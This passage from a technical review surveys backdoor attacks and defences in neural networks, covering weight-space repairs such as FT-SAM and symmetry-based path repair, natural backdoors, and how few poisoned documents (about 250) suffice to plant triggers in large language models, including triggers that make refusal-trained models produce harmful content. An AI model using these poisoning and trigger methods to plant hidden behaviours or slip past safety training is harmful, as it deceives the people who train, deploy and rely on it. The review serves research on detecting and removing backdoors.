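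The weights had hardly moved because the network already classified the clean images well, which made the gradients tiny. The gradients were no larger for the neurons involved in the backdoor than for the others. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a failure to escape a local minimum, and *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, repeats the explanation.

Tiny gradients can come from flat regions of the loss, so they do not prove that loss barriers surround the model. In the two-weight example, the loss is convex and has no barriers. The gradient on the clean inputs is still exactly zero at the backdoored classifier (1, 1), so fine-tuning on those inputs changes neither weight and *w*₂ stays at 1.

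Suppose the owner adds a small penalty on large weights, such as (λ/2)‖*w*‖². The convex loss then has a single lowest point, with *w*₂ = 0. Gradient descent with small enough steps reaches it from any starting weights, and the backdoor disappears. A deep network's loss is non-convex, so even with a penalty, gradient descent may settle at a different low point where the backdoor remains.

One response is to start fine-tuning from a different point, and the survey describes a method that does this by giving part of the network new random weights. Resetting the whole network would remove the backdoor, but it would also erase everything the model learned in its original training, which a small clean sample cannot replace.

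### Sharpness-aware repair

Zhu and colleagues keep the model and change the fine-tuning. Their method, FT-SAM, uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

minimise over *w* the largest value of *L*(*w* + ε), for all ε with ‖*T*⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Here *L* is the loss on clean images, ε is a small change to the weights, and ρ limits its size. *T* is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, so large weights may change more than small ones. At every step, the method finds the change that raises the clean loss most, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and applies it to the original weights. The gradient there is larger, so the weights move. Letting large weights change more helps because neurons involved in the backdoor tended to have large weights.

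Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 95.7% before repair, 38.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.5% after FT-SAM. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 91.2% to 92.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning worked much better against some triggers than others. It cut the success rate of a simple patch from 93.8% to 1.7%, but that of a trigger designed to avoid conspicuous high-frequency patterns only from 99.1% to 93.9%. Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning therefore depends on the trigger as well as on the loss landscape.

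FT-SAM can act on a backdoor only if clean images influence the weights that produce it. It would fail in the two-weight example because the gradient for *w*₂ on clean inputs is zero everywhere.

Sharpness-aware training can also help the attacker. Ma and colleagues tested it with attackers who take a trained agent, implant a backdoor by training it further, and republish it. In robotic tasks, sharpness-aware training raised the average attack success rate from 0.178 to 0.326. It made almost no difference when attackers poisoned agents from the start of training. The method stabilises whatever behaviour the agent learns from its training data, so it can entrench a backdoor when the data are poisoned, even though it removes backdoors when the data are clean.

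A low attack success rate after repair may also be misleading. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, retrained repaired models for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. The backdoor quickly returned after every standard repair they tested, including FT-SAM. Clean models retrained the same way did not acquire it. The backdoor also did not return in models repaired by training on images with the real trigger and correct labels, but this repair requires the defender to know the trigger.

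To explain the difference, Min and colleagues tested mixtures of each backdoored model and its repaired version, moving in a straight line from the first to the second. On the way to models repaired with the real trigger, the attack stopped working almost at once, while more than 80% of the mixture still came from the backdoored model. With the standard repairs, it kept working much further along the line. They conclude that backdoored and repaired models lie in separate basins and that standard repairs stop too close to the edge. But they plotted how often the attack failed, which is bound to be low at the backdoored end and high at the repaired end. The curves show how far the backdoor extends towards the repaired model, but not that a ridge in the clean loss would hold a model in place.

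Their own repair computes each gradient at a point partway back towards the backdoored model, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies that gradient to the current weights. It uses reconstructed triggers, so the defender doesn't need the real ones. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with π = 5%, average attack success was 2.2% after this repair and 4.6% after the retraining test. Average clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%.

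### Curved paths between solutions

Even within one basin, the straight line between two solutions may cross higher ground. The two-weight network with the loss (*ab* − 1)² shows how. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, but halfway between them *a* and *b* are both 1.25 and the loss is 0.32. A curved path avoids the rise. A quadratic Bézier curve between weight settings *A* and *B* has the form

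(1 − *t*)²*A* + 2*t*(1 − *t*)*C* + *t*²*B*,

where *t* runs from 0 to 1 and the control point *C* determines the bend. With *C* = (0.75, 0.75), the halfway point is (1, 1) and the loss stays below 0.001 all the way.

Researchers found in 2018 that such curves could also join deep networks from separate training runs, a property known as mode connectivity. To find a curve, they fixed the two networks as end points and trained *C* so that the networks along the path had low loss. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used this property to repair backdoored networks. They trained a curve between two backdoored networks on a small clean sample, then used a network from the curve as the repaired model.

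The attack success rate dropped from nearly 100% to nearly zero within the first tenth of the path. The advantage over fine-tuning depended on the data. On house numbers, with 250 clean images, both methods kept 89% clean accuracy, but attack success was 4% on the path and 63% after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, both methods removed the backdoor, but the path kept more clean accuracy. Random changes to the weights did not work. In a test of 1,000 noisy versions of a backdoored network, clean accuracy was low and the trigger still worked.

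An owner usually has only one copy of a suspicious model, so Zhao and colleagues suggested fine-tuning a copy and connecting the two models. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that this often fails. Fine-tuning hardly changes the copy, so the same neurons detect the trigger at both ends of the path. Mixing two nearly identical detectors still produces a detector, and training the path on clean images does not penalize it. Peng and colleagues report that the loss on triggered inputs stays low along the whole path, but they measure it against the attacker's label; measured against the correct labels, the loss has to be high while the backdoor works.

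### A path to a rearranged copy

Peng and colleagues' remedy uses permutation symmetry. Reordering the neurons within a layer does not change a network's output, provided that each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of 512 neurons can be arranged in more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways, and each arrangement is a different point in weight space that produces the same behaviour.

A small road-sign network shows what happens between two arrangements. Let *s* be 1 for a stop sign and −1 for a speed limit, and let *y* be 2 if the sign has a yellow sticker and 0 if not. One neuron reads the sign, the other detects the sticker, and a positive score means "stop sign":

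score = 3 · max(0, *s*) − 2 · max(0, *y*) − 1.

Swapping the neurons leaves every score unchanged. Averaging the weights of the original and the swapped copy gives two identical neurons, max(0, (*s* + *y*)/2), each with an outgoing weight of ½. The averaged network no longer recognises stop signs, but training on clean signs can fix this by raising both outgoing weights to 1.5.

| Network | Stop sign | Speed limit | Stop sign with sticker |
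|---|---|---|---|
| Original or swapped copy | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Average of the two | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Average after training on clean signs | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |

Averaging destroys both the network's ability to read signs and the rule the attacker taught it, and clean data restores only the first. A sticker would still affect the repaired network, now by making it mistake a speed limit sign for a stop sign, but the network no longer follows the attacker's rule.

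The full method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), works as follows:

1. Copy the backdoored network and rearrange the copy's neurons so that, on clean images, their responses differ as much as possible from those of the neurons in the same positions in the original.
2. Train a Bézier curve between the two on clean images and take the network at *t* = 0.4. The backdoor is weaker there, but so is clean accuracy.
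3. Rearrange that network to match the original as closely as possible, train a second curve between them, and again take the network at *t* = 0.4. This recovers much of the clean accuracy.
4. Fine-tune the result slightly and repeat the whole process, three times in total for ordinary classifiers.

Peng and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the average loss along the curve is highest when the end points are maximally misaligned and lowest when they are aligned. The proof assumes, among other things, that the compared curves bend equally in each layer. When the bound is higher, the loss on triggered inputs can be higher but need not be, and the same is true for clean inputs, so the main evidence is experimental.

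The table gives attack success rates from their tests, in which each defender had 5% of the clean training data. SAPA and SBL are attacks that steer the backdoored model towards flat regions of the loss landscape. π refers to the whole training set.

| Attack and data | π | No repair | Path to fine-tuned copy | FT-SAM | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 88.7% | 7.6% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
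| Blend, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 94.9% | 93.1% | 49.4% | 12.5% |
| SAPA, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 79.8% | 7.4% |
| Blend, ImageNet100 | 1% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 82.0% | 6.4% |
| SBL with blend, ImageNet100 | 1% | 99.2% | 95.8% | 92.7% | 8.9% |

FT-SAM does much worse here than in its original tests, especially against attacks designed to produce flatness. TSC reduced the success rate of every attack to below 15%, even when the attackers knew the method and had trained a curve of backdoored networks in advance. It also worked on the image half of CLIP, a model that links images with text. In one test on CLIP, TSC cut attack success from 99.9% to 0.9%, while using a path to a fine-tuned copy had no effect.

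The defense also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Against the blended trigger on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 75.9%, compared with 83.9% for FT-SAM.

This repair could not work in a convex landscape, because the average of two solutions would be another solution, and mixing a network with its rearranged copy would not disturb anything. Non-convexity can make a backdoor harder to remove by ordinary fine-tuning, but here the high-loss region between equivalent networks breaks the backdoor.

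### How far the weights must move

A repair also has to move the weights far enough to change the model's answers. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate the smallest change to one layer that produces a chosen change in output. Let the columns of *Z* be the layer's inputs for a set of examples, and let Δ hold the required changes in the layer's outputs. The smallest change to the weights is

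Δ*W* = Δ*Z*⁺,

where *Z*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *Z*, a substitute for the inverse that also exists when *Z* has none. The formula assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, so that the desired final output determines what this layer must produce. It is exact if some change to the layer meets all the requirements at once, and otherwise gives the best compromise in the least-squares sense.

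Suppose the change must affect one triggered input and leave all clean outputs alone. The formula then implies that

size of Δ*W* = (required change in the layer's output) / (length of the part of the triggered input that no combination of clean inputs can produce).

In the two-weight example, the score of the triggered input (−1, 2) must rise from −1 to 1, a change of 2. The part of this input that clean inputs cannot produce is (0, 2), which has length 2. The smallest weight change that leaves clean scores unaffected therefore has size 2/2 = 1, from (1, 0) to (1, 1). When the trigger produces a strong signal in a direction that clean inputs do not use, a small weight change can add a backdoor, and an equally small one can remove it. However, the defender needs the triggered input to use the formula.

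For changes to any number of layers, Evans and Tanner prove a looser bound. Let γ be the margin, the gap between the score of the model's current label for an input and the next highest score. Let *L* be a limit on how strongly a change in the weights can affect the scores. A change of size ‖Δθ‖ can alter the label only if

‖Δθ‖ ≥ γ / (√2 · *L*).

Any change to the weights smaller than this distance is guaranteed to leave the label as it was. If the input is triggered, a repair that small cannot have removed the backdoor. A larger change may or may not succeed, because the bound gives only a distance and not the direction in which the weights must move.

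Evans and Tanner apply the bound to backdoors that stay dormant until the owner compresses the model. In one image classifier, reducing the last layer's weights from rank 10 to rank 8 raised the attack success rate from 10% to 96%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They also tested pruning, which sets some weights to zero, on a single image with γ = 2.55 and an estimated *L* of 564. The guarantee covers weight changes of up to about 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights changed them by 0.0020, which is within that limit. The label did not flip until 17% were pruned, a change of 0.091, almost thirty times the limit. The guarantee is therefore conservative, and its reliability depends on the estimate of *L*.

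Neither formula depends on whether the landscape is convex. Both measure the distance a repair must cover, while non-convexity affects whether training on clean data will cover that distance.

Non-convexity helps explain why backdoors are hard to remove more than why they are easy to implant or hard to detect. Implanting one requires only a model that can represent the attacker's rule and training data that the rule helps fit, and both are possible in a convex problem. Detection is hard partly because different solutions can have the same clean loss, but spare parameters are enough to cause this without non-convexity. Non-convexity matters for removal because it means clean retraining is not guaranteed to erase the effects of earlier training, although the success of TSC shows that a backdoor can still be removed.

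## The rival explanation that a trigger is an ordinary feature of the data

Training favors the attacker's rule because a model that learns it makes fewer errors on the poisoned training set. According to the rival explanation, this accounts for most of why deep networks are easy to backdoor. In the training set that Chen and colleagues poisoned, for example, the attacker's glasses were an excellent predictor of one person's name. Any learner that can pick up rare but reliable rules should therefore learn this one, whatever its dimension, decision boundary or loss landscape.

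The attacker's rule must apply only to rare inputs. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes triggers that are ordinary features of a scene or a text, such as an unusual car colour or a certain combination of words. A model that follows the attacker's rule for cars of that colour misclassifies them, so clean accuracy would fall noticeably if such cars were common.

### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

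Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They begin with the common practice of looking for poisoned examples as outliers, which comes from robust statistics. Analysts in that field know the general shape of the distribution that most of the data come from, such as a bell curve, and suspect points that do not fit it, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

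An attacker can therefore choose a trigger that looks like an ordinary part of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. An honest collector might have gathered similar pictures, so a detector cannot distinguish an attack from honest collection using the pictures alone.

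Some triggers work without any tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model trained on the original ImageNet data classify it as "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers push CIFAR-10 models towards "deer". *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes how to search existing collections for objects that already appear next to others. Relabelling those photographs turns them into poisoned examples with a physical trigger.

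Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. Some defences assume that the network represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones, but an attacker who knows this can make the representations similar. Others assume that the trigger is small, which is false when the trigger is a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples never help the model on clean data, but an attack that keeps all labels correct can violate this assumption.

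The argument works best for attacks like the one with hats. A stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" is easier to catch, because anyone who looks can see that the label is wrong. Catching it this way also assumes something about the data, that someone knows the right labels, but the owner of a small training set can check them by hand.

### The strongest feature

The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues prefer is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "has cat ears" or "contains a red square". Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average margin on examples with the feature, meaning how clearly it favours their training label, after training on exactly *k* other examples that have the feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such example:

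*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*).

One more picture of a rare dog breed helps the model a lot with that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes almost nothing. If the attacker has poisoned *p* examples, the assumption is that, when strength is measured at some chosen fraction of *p*, the trigger exceeds every other feature that *p* examples share by at least a fixed amount. This strength is different from α, because a faint pattern can be a strong feature if the model learns it from few examples.

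The attack's success gives the assumption some support. A clean model does badly on triggered inputs, so *g*(0) is low, and a successful attack makes *g*(*p*) high. If the margin rises from −2 to 6 over 500 poisoned examples, the average gain is 0.016 per example, so the strength must reach at least 0.016 at some point. But this does not show at which point, or rule out a stronger natural feature.

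Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption on eight attacks against CIFAR-10. For each one they trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of the poisoned data, usually half. They then fitted a linear formula for every image that predicts its margin from which training images were present. The coefficients measure the influence of each training image, and the strength of a feature is approximately

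(average influence of examples with the feature) − (average influence of examples without it),

where both averages refer to influence on examples that have the feature. Poisoned images should therefore form a group whose members strongly support one another.

In seven of the eight attacks, this measure ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one 97% to 99.9% of the time. In the remaining attack, with π = 5%, the figure was 61%. Half the training set still contained about 1,250 poisoned images. The networks had learned the trigger so thoroughly from these that one more made almost no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random 30% samples of the training set instead, the figure rose to 99%.

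These tests used the true list of poisoned images. A defender doesn't have that list and must search for the poisoned images, and an exact search is NP-hard. An approximate search ranked poisoned images above clean ones 74% to 96% of the time. Khaddaj and colleagues then deleted the top-ranked tenth of the training set (a fifth in the difficult case) and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images had been as low as 11% before the deletion and was between 83% and 85% in all eight settings after retraining. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

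These results support the assumption for standard attacks but do not show that it is the only useful one. An older defence, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help on clean data, did better on triggered images in six of the eight settings. It did worse in the other two, where the attacker had left all labels correct.

### Weak triggers

An attacker could choose a trigger that is weaker than some natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then make a more effective trigger than the planted one, so there would be no reason for a defence to target the planted one first. That is a fair answer for someone studying how outsiders could manipulate a model, but it does not help an owner who wants to remove the attacker's images, because the method would delete useful photographs and leave the poisoned ones in place.

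The experiments show that an attack can be fairly ineffective even when its trigger is the strongest feature of its size. One attack with correct labels reduced accuracy only from 87% on clean images to 76% on triggered ones, but the strength measure still ranked the poisoned images almost perfectly.

*BackWeak* (2025) presents a different kind of weak trigger. The attacker fine-tunes a teacher model with a small learning rate, and the backdoor passes to a student model that learns by imitating the teacher. One standard detector, which amplifies an input and raises an alarm if the prediction stays unusually stable, missed these triggers. A trigger evidently need not dominate a model's behaviour to be useful to an attacker. This does not refute the assumption made by Khaddaj and colleagues, because the experiment did not measure strength as they define it.

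### Backdoors nobody planted

If triggers are ordinary features, models trained on clean data should have backdoors too. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 downloaded models: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two that analyse program code. The 2024 revision by Tao, Cheng and colleagues, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, leaves out the two code models. Both versions report 315 backdoors, with at least one in every model.

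Their definition of a backdoor has four conditions:

1. The model is accurate on clean inputs.
2. Inputs with the trigger receive the label the attacker wants.
3. The same trigger, or the same rule for producing it, works on most inputs.
4. A person would still classify the triggered input as before.

Nobody can write human perception as a formula, so in practice Tao and colleagues limited how much the trigger may change an input, measured for instance by the number of pixels changed. They set the limit at the size of comparable planted triggers. The definition doesn't depend on how the weakness arose. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose its trigger, but one who exploits a natural backdoor has to find a trigger that the model already responds to.

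In one standard image classifier, they found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that changed the model's output to the target label for 94% of 50,000 test photographs. A planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped 90% of the classifications.

The table shows average attack success rates for some of the trigger types they tried on 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers.

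| Type of natural trigger | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Half of another image | 99.95% |
| Small patch | 88% |
| Faint blended pattern | 86% |
| Colour filter | 68% |
| Slight warping of lines | 32% |

The highest figure is the least surprising, because it is reasonable to classify a picture that is half aeroplane as an aeroplane. The lowest figure, for warped lines, is more informative. Attackers can plant a backdoor with this trigger, but Tao and colleagues found no effective natural counterpart, which they attribute to the absence of such warping in real scenes. We would expect this if natural backdoors come from features in the data.

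Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65 of these backdoors, all of them patches. These scanners are meant to detect planted triggers, but they can also flag a model that nobody has attacked. The total of 315 depends on the search, since Tao and colleagues tried only a few target labels per model and a fixed list of trigger types.

They consider the training data the main cause. Triggers they constructed on three networks usually worked more than 70% of the time on networks with other architectures. When they trained three models on different random 80% samples of the same data, each model's trigger worked on the other two between 81% and 96% of the time, and all three triggers were mostly blue. Changes to the training settings made less difference. Smaller batches, for example, lowered attack success by about 20 percentage points.

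Architecture also matters, however. Triggers from a convolutional network rarely worked on a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and learns which ones to compare. But one trigger from the transformer succeeded 80% of the time on the transformer and 72% of the time on the convolutional network. It resembled the target class, while the convolutional network's own triggers looked like random pixels. The data therefore explain the recognisable triggers better than the random-looking ones.

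Planted and natural triggers also behave differently in a trained model. The detection method STRIP overlays a suspicious image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays the same. With a planted trigger, it tends to. With natural patch triggers that worked on every class, the prediction changed so often that STRIP missed at least a fifth of the triggered images in 16 of 20 models. A trigger may be impossible to tell from a natural feature in the training set and still affect the trained model in an unusual way.

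### Improbable prompts for language models

Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, looked for natural backdoors in four language models with about 7 billion parameters, all trained to refuse harmful requests. They searched for meaningless strings of text fragments that make a model produce harmful content without any request for it. For 50 kinds of harmful content, the search succeeded in 52% of cases on Gemma, 62% on Llama 2, 64% on Qwen 2.5 and 90% on Mistral. The search took many more attempts than attacks that start from a meaningful prompt.

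The models assigned these strings extremely low probabilities, far below those of ordinary text. Rando and Vaiter take this as evidence that the backdoors emerged by themselves during training. But the low probabilities fit poorly with the idea that a trigger is a feature of the data, since a model cannot learn from a string that never occurs in its training data. They are at least as consistent with a geometric account, in which a model's behaviour is largely unconstrained far from its training inputs.

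These strings also have more in common with adversarial examples than with triggers in the usual sense. A trigger works when someone adds it to many different inputs, but each of these strings is the entire input, and the search produced it for one particular harmful output.

### From adversarial examples to backdoors

An adversarial example is usually specific to one input, but researchers have also found universal perturbations, small changes that each fool a model on most inputs. Natural backdoors are similar, but Tao and colleagues distinguish the two because a backdoor has a chosen target label and its trigger may be clearly visible.

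Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, prove a more formal connection. They study federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. An attacker who controls some devices can send back altered weights. The theorem concerns a list of clean inputs and a list of *m* inputs that the attacker wants misclassified. Suppose that a change no longer than ε is enough to turn each of the *m* inputs into an adversarial example with the attacker's label. Under a condition on one layer of the network, new weights *W*′ for that layer then exist that misclassify all *m* inputs *without* any change to them and leave the clean outputs as they were. The weights move by at most

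‖*W*′ − *W*‖ ≤ ε√*m* / ρ,

where ρ measures how far the layer's inputs are from being linearly dependent. For ε = 0.5, *m* = 100 and ρ = 2, the limit is 2.5.

The proof works as follows. Let *z* be the vector that the layer receives for some input, and for each of the attacker's inputs, let *z̃* be the vector it would receive if the input had the adversarial change. The new weights must satisfy

*W*′*z* = *Wz* for every clean input, and

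*W*′*z* = *Wz̃* for every input the attacker has chosen.

The later layers then receive the same signal as they would from an adversarial example, so they produce the attacker's label. Each input gives one vector equation, and the equations can be solved together if the vectors *z* are linearly independent. The proof uses the smallest solution, much as Evans and Tanner do.

Linear independence requires the layer to have at least as many input dimensions as there are examples on both lists, so a layer with 512 inputs cannot meet this condition for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The theorem therefore needs spare dimensions, as the geometric explanation does.

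Where the condition holds, a backdoor exists even without adversarial examples, because the equations still have a solution if one replaces *z̃* with the vector of any clean input that already has the attacker's label. Adversarial examples also guarantee that a small change to the weights is enough.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues infer that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. The reverse does not follow, so a model that resists adversarial examples may still be easy to backdoor. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that making networks more robust to adversarial examples made them more vulnerable to backdoors. The paper's NeurIPS (2020) meta-review suggests that this happens because robust networks rely on different features and pick up triggers more readily when the trigger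 is consistent with the class. Gao, Wu and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, later found that the effect depends on the type and size of the perturbations used in training.

A planted trigger also gives the attacker more control. The attacker picks it in advance and doesn't have to compute a new change for each input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes cryptographic backdoors that differ from adversarial examples in further ways:

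- An attacker can add one even if the original training method produces no adversarial examples.
- Only someone with a secret key can use it, whereas anyone might find an adversarial example.
- It can enter through the random numbers used in training, even if the owner verifies every other step.
- The necessary change to an input is much smaller, of the order of *d*^ε for a small ε (here an exponent), compared with √*d*.

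With 784 pixels and an exponent of 0.1, these two sizes are about 2 and 28, leaving out constants.

The distinction can be hard to see in experiments. According to *BackWeak*, many earlier attacks on student models relied largely on triggers that were strong adversarial perturbations in their own right. Testing the trigger on a clean model would reveal this.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations overlap. Geometry determines how easily a model can store a rule, and the data determine which rule it stores. Both appear in the theory of Flynn and colleagues, where the attacker's labels and π train the model to respond to the trigger, and the covariance Σ determines how easily it can do so. Because Σ is a property of the data, this geometry does not depend on the network alone.

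The training data best explain what a model learns about a trigger. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues poisoned a CIFAR-10 model with pictures of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". CIFAR-10 contains no such planes, so at first the model's only examples of them came from the attacker. When honest participants also held some of these pictures, correctly labelled, the attack became less effective even though the architecture had not changed. The same happened in four other tasks.

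Geometry explains why some triggers work better than others that are equally well represented in the data. Flynn and colleagues tested 20 triggers at equal strength and π, and those in low-variance directions worked best. Counting how often each trigger accompanies the label would not predict this. The training data also can't explain backdoors made by direct editing, because an attacker can insert a rule that is absent from every training example.

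*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) complicates the idea that a model stores the trigger as a single feature. After standard defences made a model unlearn the known trigger, other perturbations still activated the backdoor, so the model had apparently learned to respond to a whole region of its internal space. However, the researchers computed these perturbations separately for each input, so they may partly be ordinary adversarial examples.

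Hayase and Oh's comparison of two kernels comes closest to a direct test. Both kernels had the same clean accuracy, but one was far harder to backdoor, which counts against the claim that any accurate learner will pick up the trigger. However, the resistant kernel may simply be bad at learning rare rules, and its clean accuracy would barely show this because rare cases have little effect on an average. Hayase and Oh also designed the poisoned images separately for each kernel, so the two did not learn from the same data.

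A better experiment would compare a trigger with an equally rare natural feature. Suppose a training set contains 250 photographs with a planted trigger and 250 of an unusual dog breed that models misclassify unless they have seen examples of it. Researchers would train several kinds of model on this set, choose those with equal clean accuracy, and measure how well each had learned the trigger and the breed. They would then repeat this with the trigger in directions of higher and lower variance.

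If a trigger is just another rare feature, models that fail to learn it should also fail to learn the breed, and the trigger's direction should matter little. If geometry has a separate effect, changing the trigger's direction or the type of model should change attack success but not accuracy on the breed. Finding a model that learned the breed but ignored the trigger would be especially useful, because it would show that a model can resist a backdoor and still learn rare cases.

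## How many poisoned examples a large language model needs

A language model can learn a rare fact from a few documents among millions, so it can presumably learn a rare trigger too. Whether a larger training set protects the model depends on whether the attack needs a fixed poison fraction π or a fixed number of documents. If it needs a fixed fraction, the attacker must supply more poisoned text as the training set grows. Even 0.1% of 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) is 260 million tokens. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger training set gives no protection and makes the poisoned documents easier to hide.

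### The 250-document experiment

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

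Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker wants the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

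With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, so π was 0.0035% in the smallest model's standard run and 0.00016% in the largest model's.

Because the researchers tried only three counts, these end results show that the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents at each model size. The threshold could more than double from the smallest model to the largest, and these results would not reveal it. The measurements taken during training are finer and also support a constant count. Models of different sizes reached similar perplexity after the same number of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

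### A second behaviour, and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also taught Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after three invented Latin words. They did this by resuming its training from saved intermediate versions. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and hardly on their share of the training data. Similar phrases rarely triggered the switch, and the poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original on standard tests of ability.

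Poisoned examples were less effective when they were packed densely into training batches. When Souly and colleagues used batches made up entirely of poisoned text, the attack needed about four batches of 1,024 examples each, or about 4,000 examples rather than 250. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses many examples on a single update.

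For fine-tuning, they trained the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. With *m* poisoned examples in a training set of *n*, the results fitted the formula

attack success rate = 0.86 · *n*^(−(0.86^*m*)).

By this formula, reaching a 60% success rate takes about 20 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 23 when *n* is 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit similar data.

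This test is less informative than it looks because the training set contained one harmful request with a refusal for every poisoned request. The attacker therefore always controlled half of the harmful requests, and only the amount of unrelated text grew. If the harmful requests are the relevant examples, π stayed at 50% throughout.

A fine-tuning test on GPT-3.5 Turbo avoids this problem. The poisoned examples paired questions containing the trigger with German answers, and the rest paired ordinary questions with English answers. Attack success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The share of poisoned examples required therefore fell about a hundredfold from the smallest set to the largest.

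### Which theory predicts a constant count

Manoj and Blum's bound on the number of poisoned examples does not depend on the amount of clean data, so it shows that a constant number can be enough for a fixed class of models. It does not explain why the number stayed the same as the models grew. The bound grows with the VC dimension of the model class, which for standard deep networks rises with the number of weights. It should therefore rise by a factor of twenty or more from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the experiment showed no such increase. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives a number that is always enough, because fewer may also be enough. The theorem also assumes a classifier that fits all its training data without error, and a language model does not do this.

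Seddik and Seddik call their law for the quadratic neuron the "theoretical counterpart" of the finding by Souly and colleagues, but the law does not predict a constant number of poisoned documents. Because πα⁴ must stay constant as the training set grows, an attacker must either keep the trigger's strength fixed and add poisoned documents in proportion, or keep the number of documents fixed and make the trigger moderately stronger. The table applies the law to the standard training runs, assuming the smallest model requires 250 poisoned documents.

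| Model size | Training tokens | π with 250 documents | Documents required if α is fixed | Relative α required with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 | 1.0 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 | 1.8 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 | 2.2 |

Every run used the same trigger string, and 250 poisoned documents were enough in all of them. A larger model might separate the string more sharply from ordinary text, which would make the trigger effectively stronger and could reconcile these results with the law. That cannot explain the GPT-3.5 results, where the model stayed the same and only the clean data grew.

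A simpler explanation is that the trigger may lie along an unused direction, one in which clean inputs vary little. Ordinary text hardly ever contains three invented Latin words, so training on clean documents may barely change the weights that respond to them. In the quadratic neuron, clean inputs do vary along the trigger's direction, so each additional clean example weakens the model's response to it.

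The two-weight classifier shows how this produces a constant count. Suppose training handles one example at a time, using the squared loss and a step size of 0.01, and the clean examples hold the first weight at 1. Clean examples do not change the second weight, *w*₂. Each poisoned example, (−1, 2) with the label +1, closes 8% of the gap between *w*₂ and its final value of 1. The attack works once *w*₂ exceeds ½, which takes nine poisoned examples, no matter how many clean ones come in between. Doubling the step size cuts the number to four. Souly and colleagues saw the same tendency on GPT-3.5, where a sixteenfold increase in the step-size setting reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

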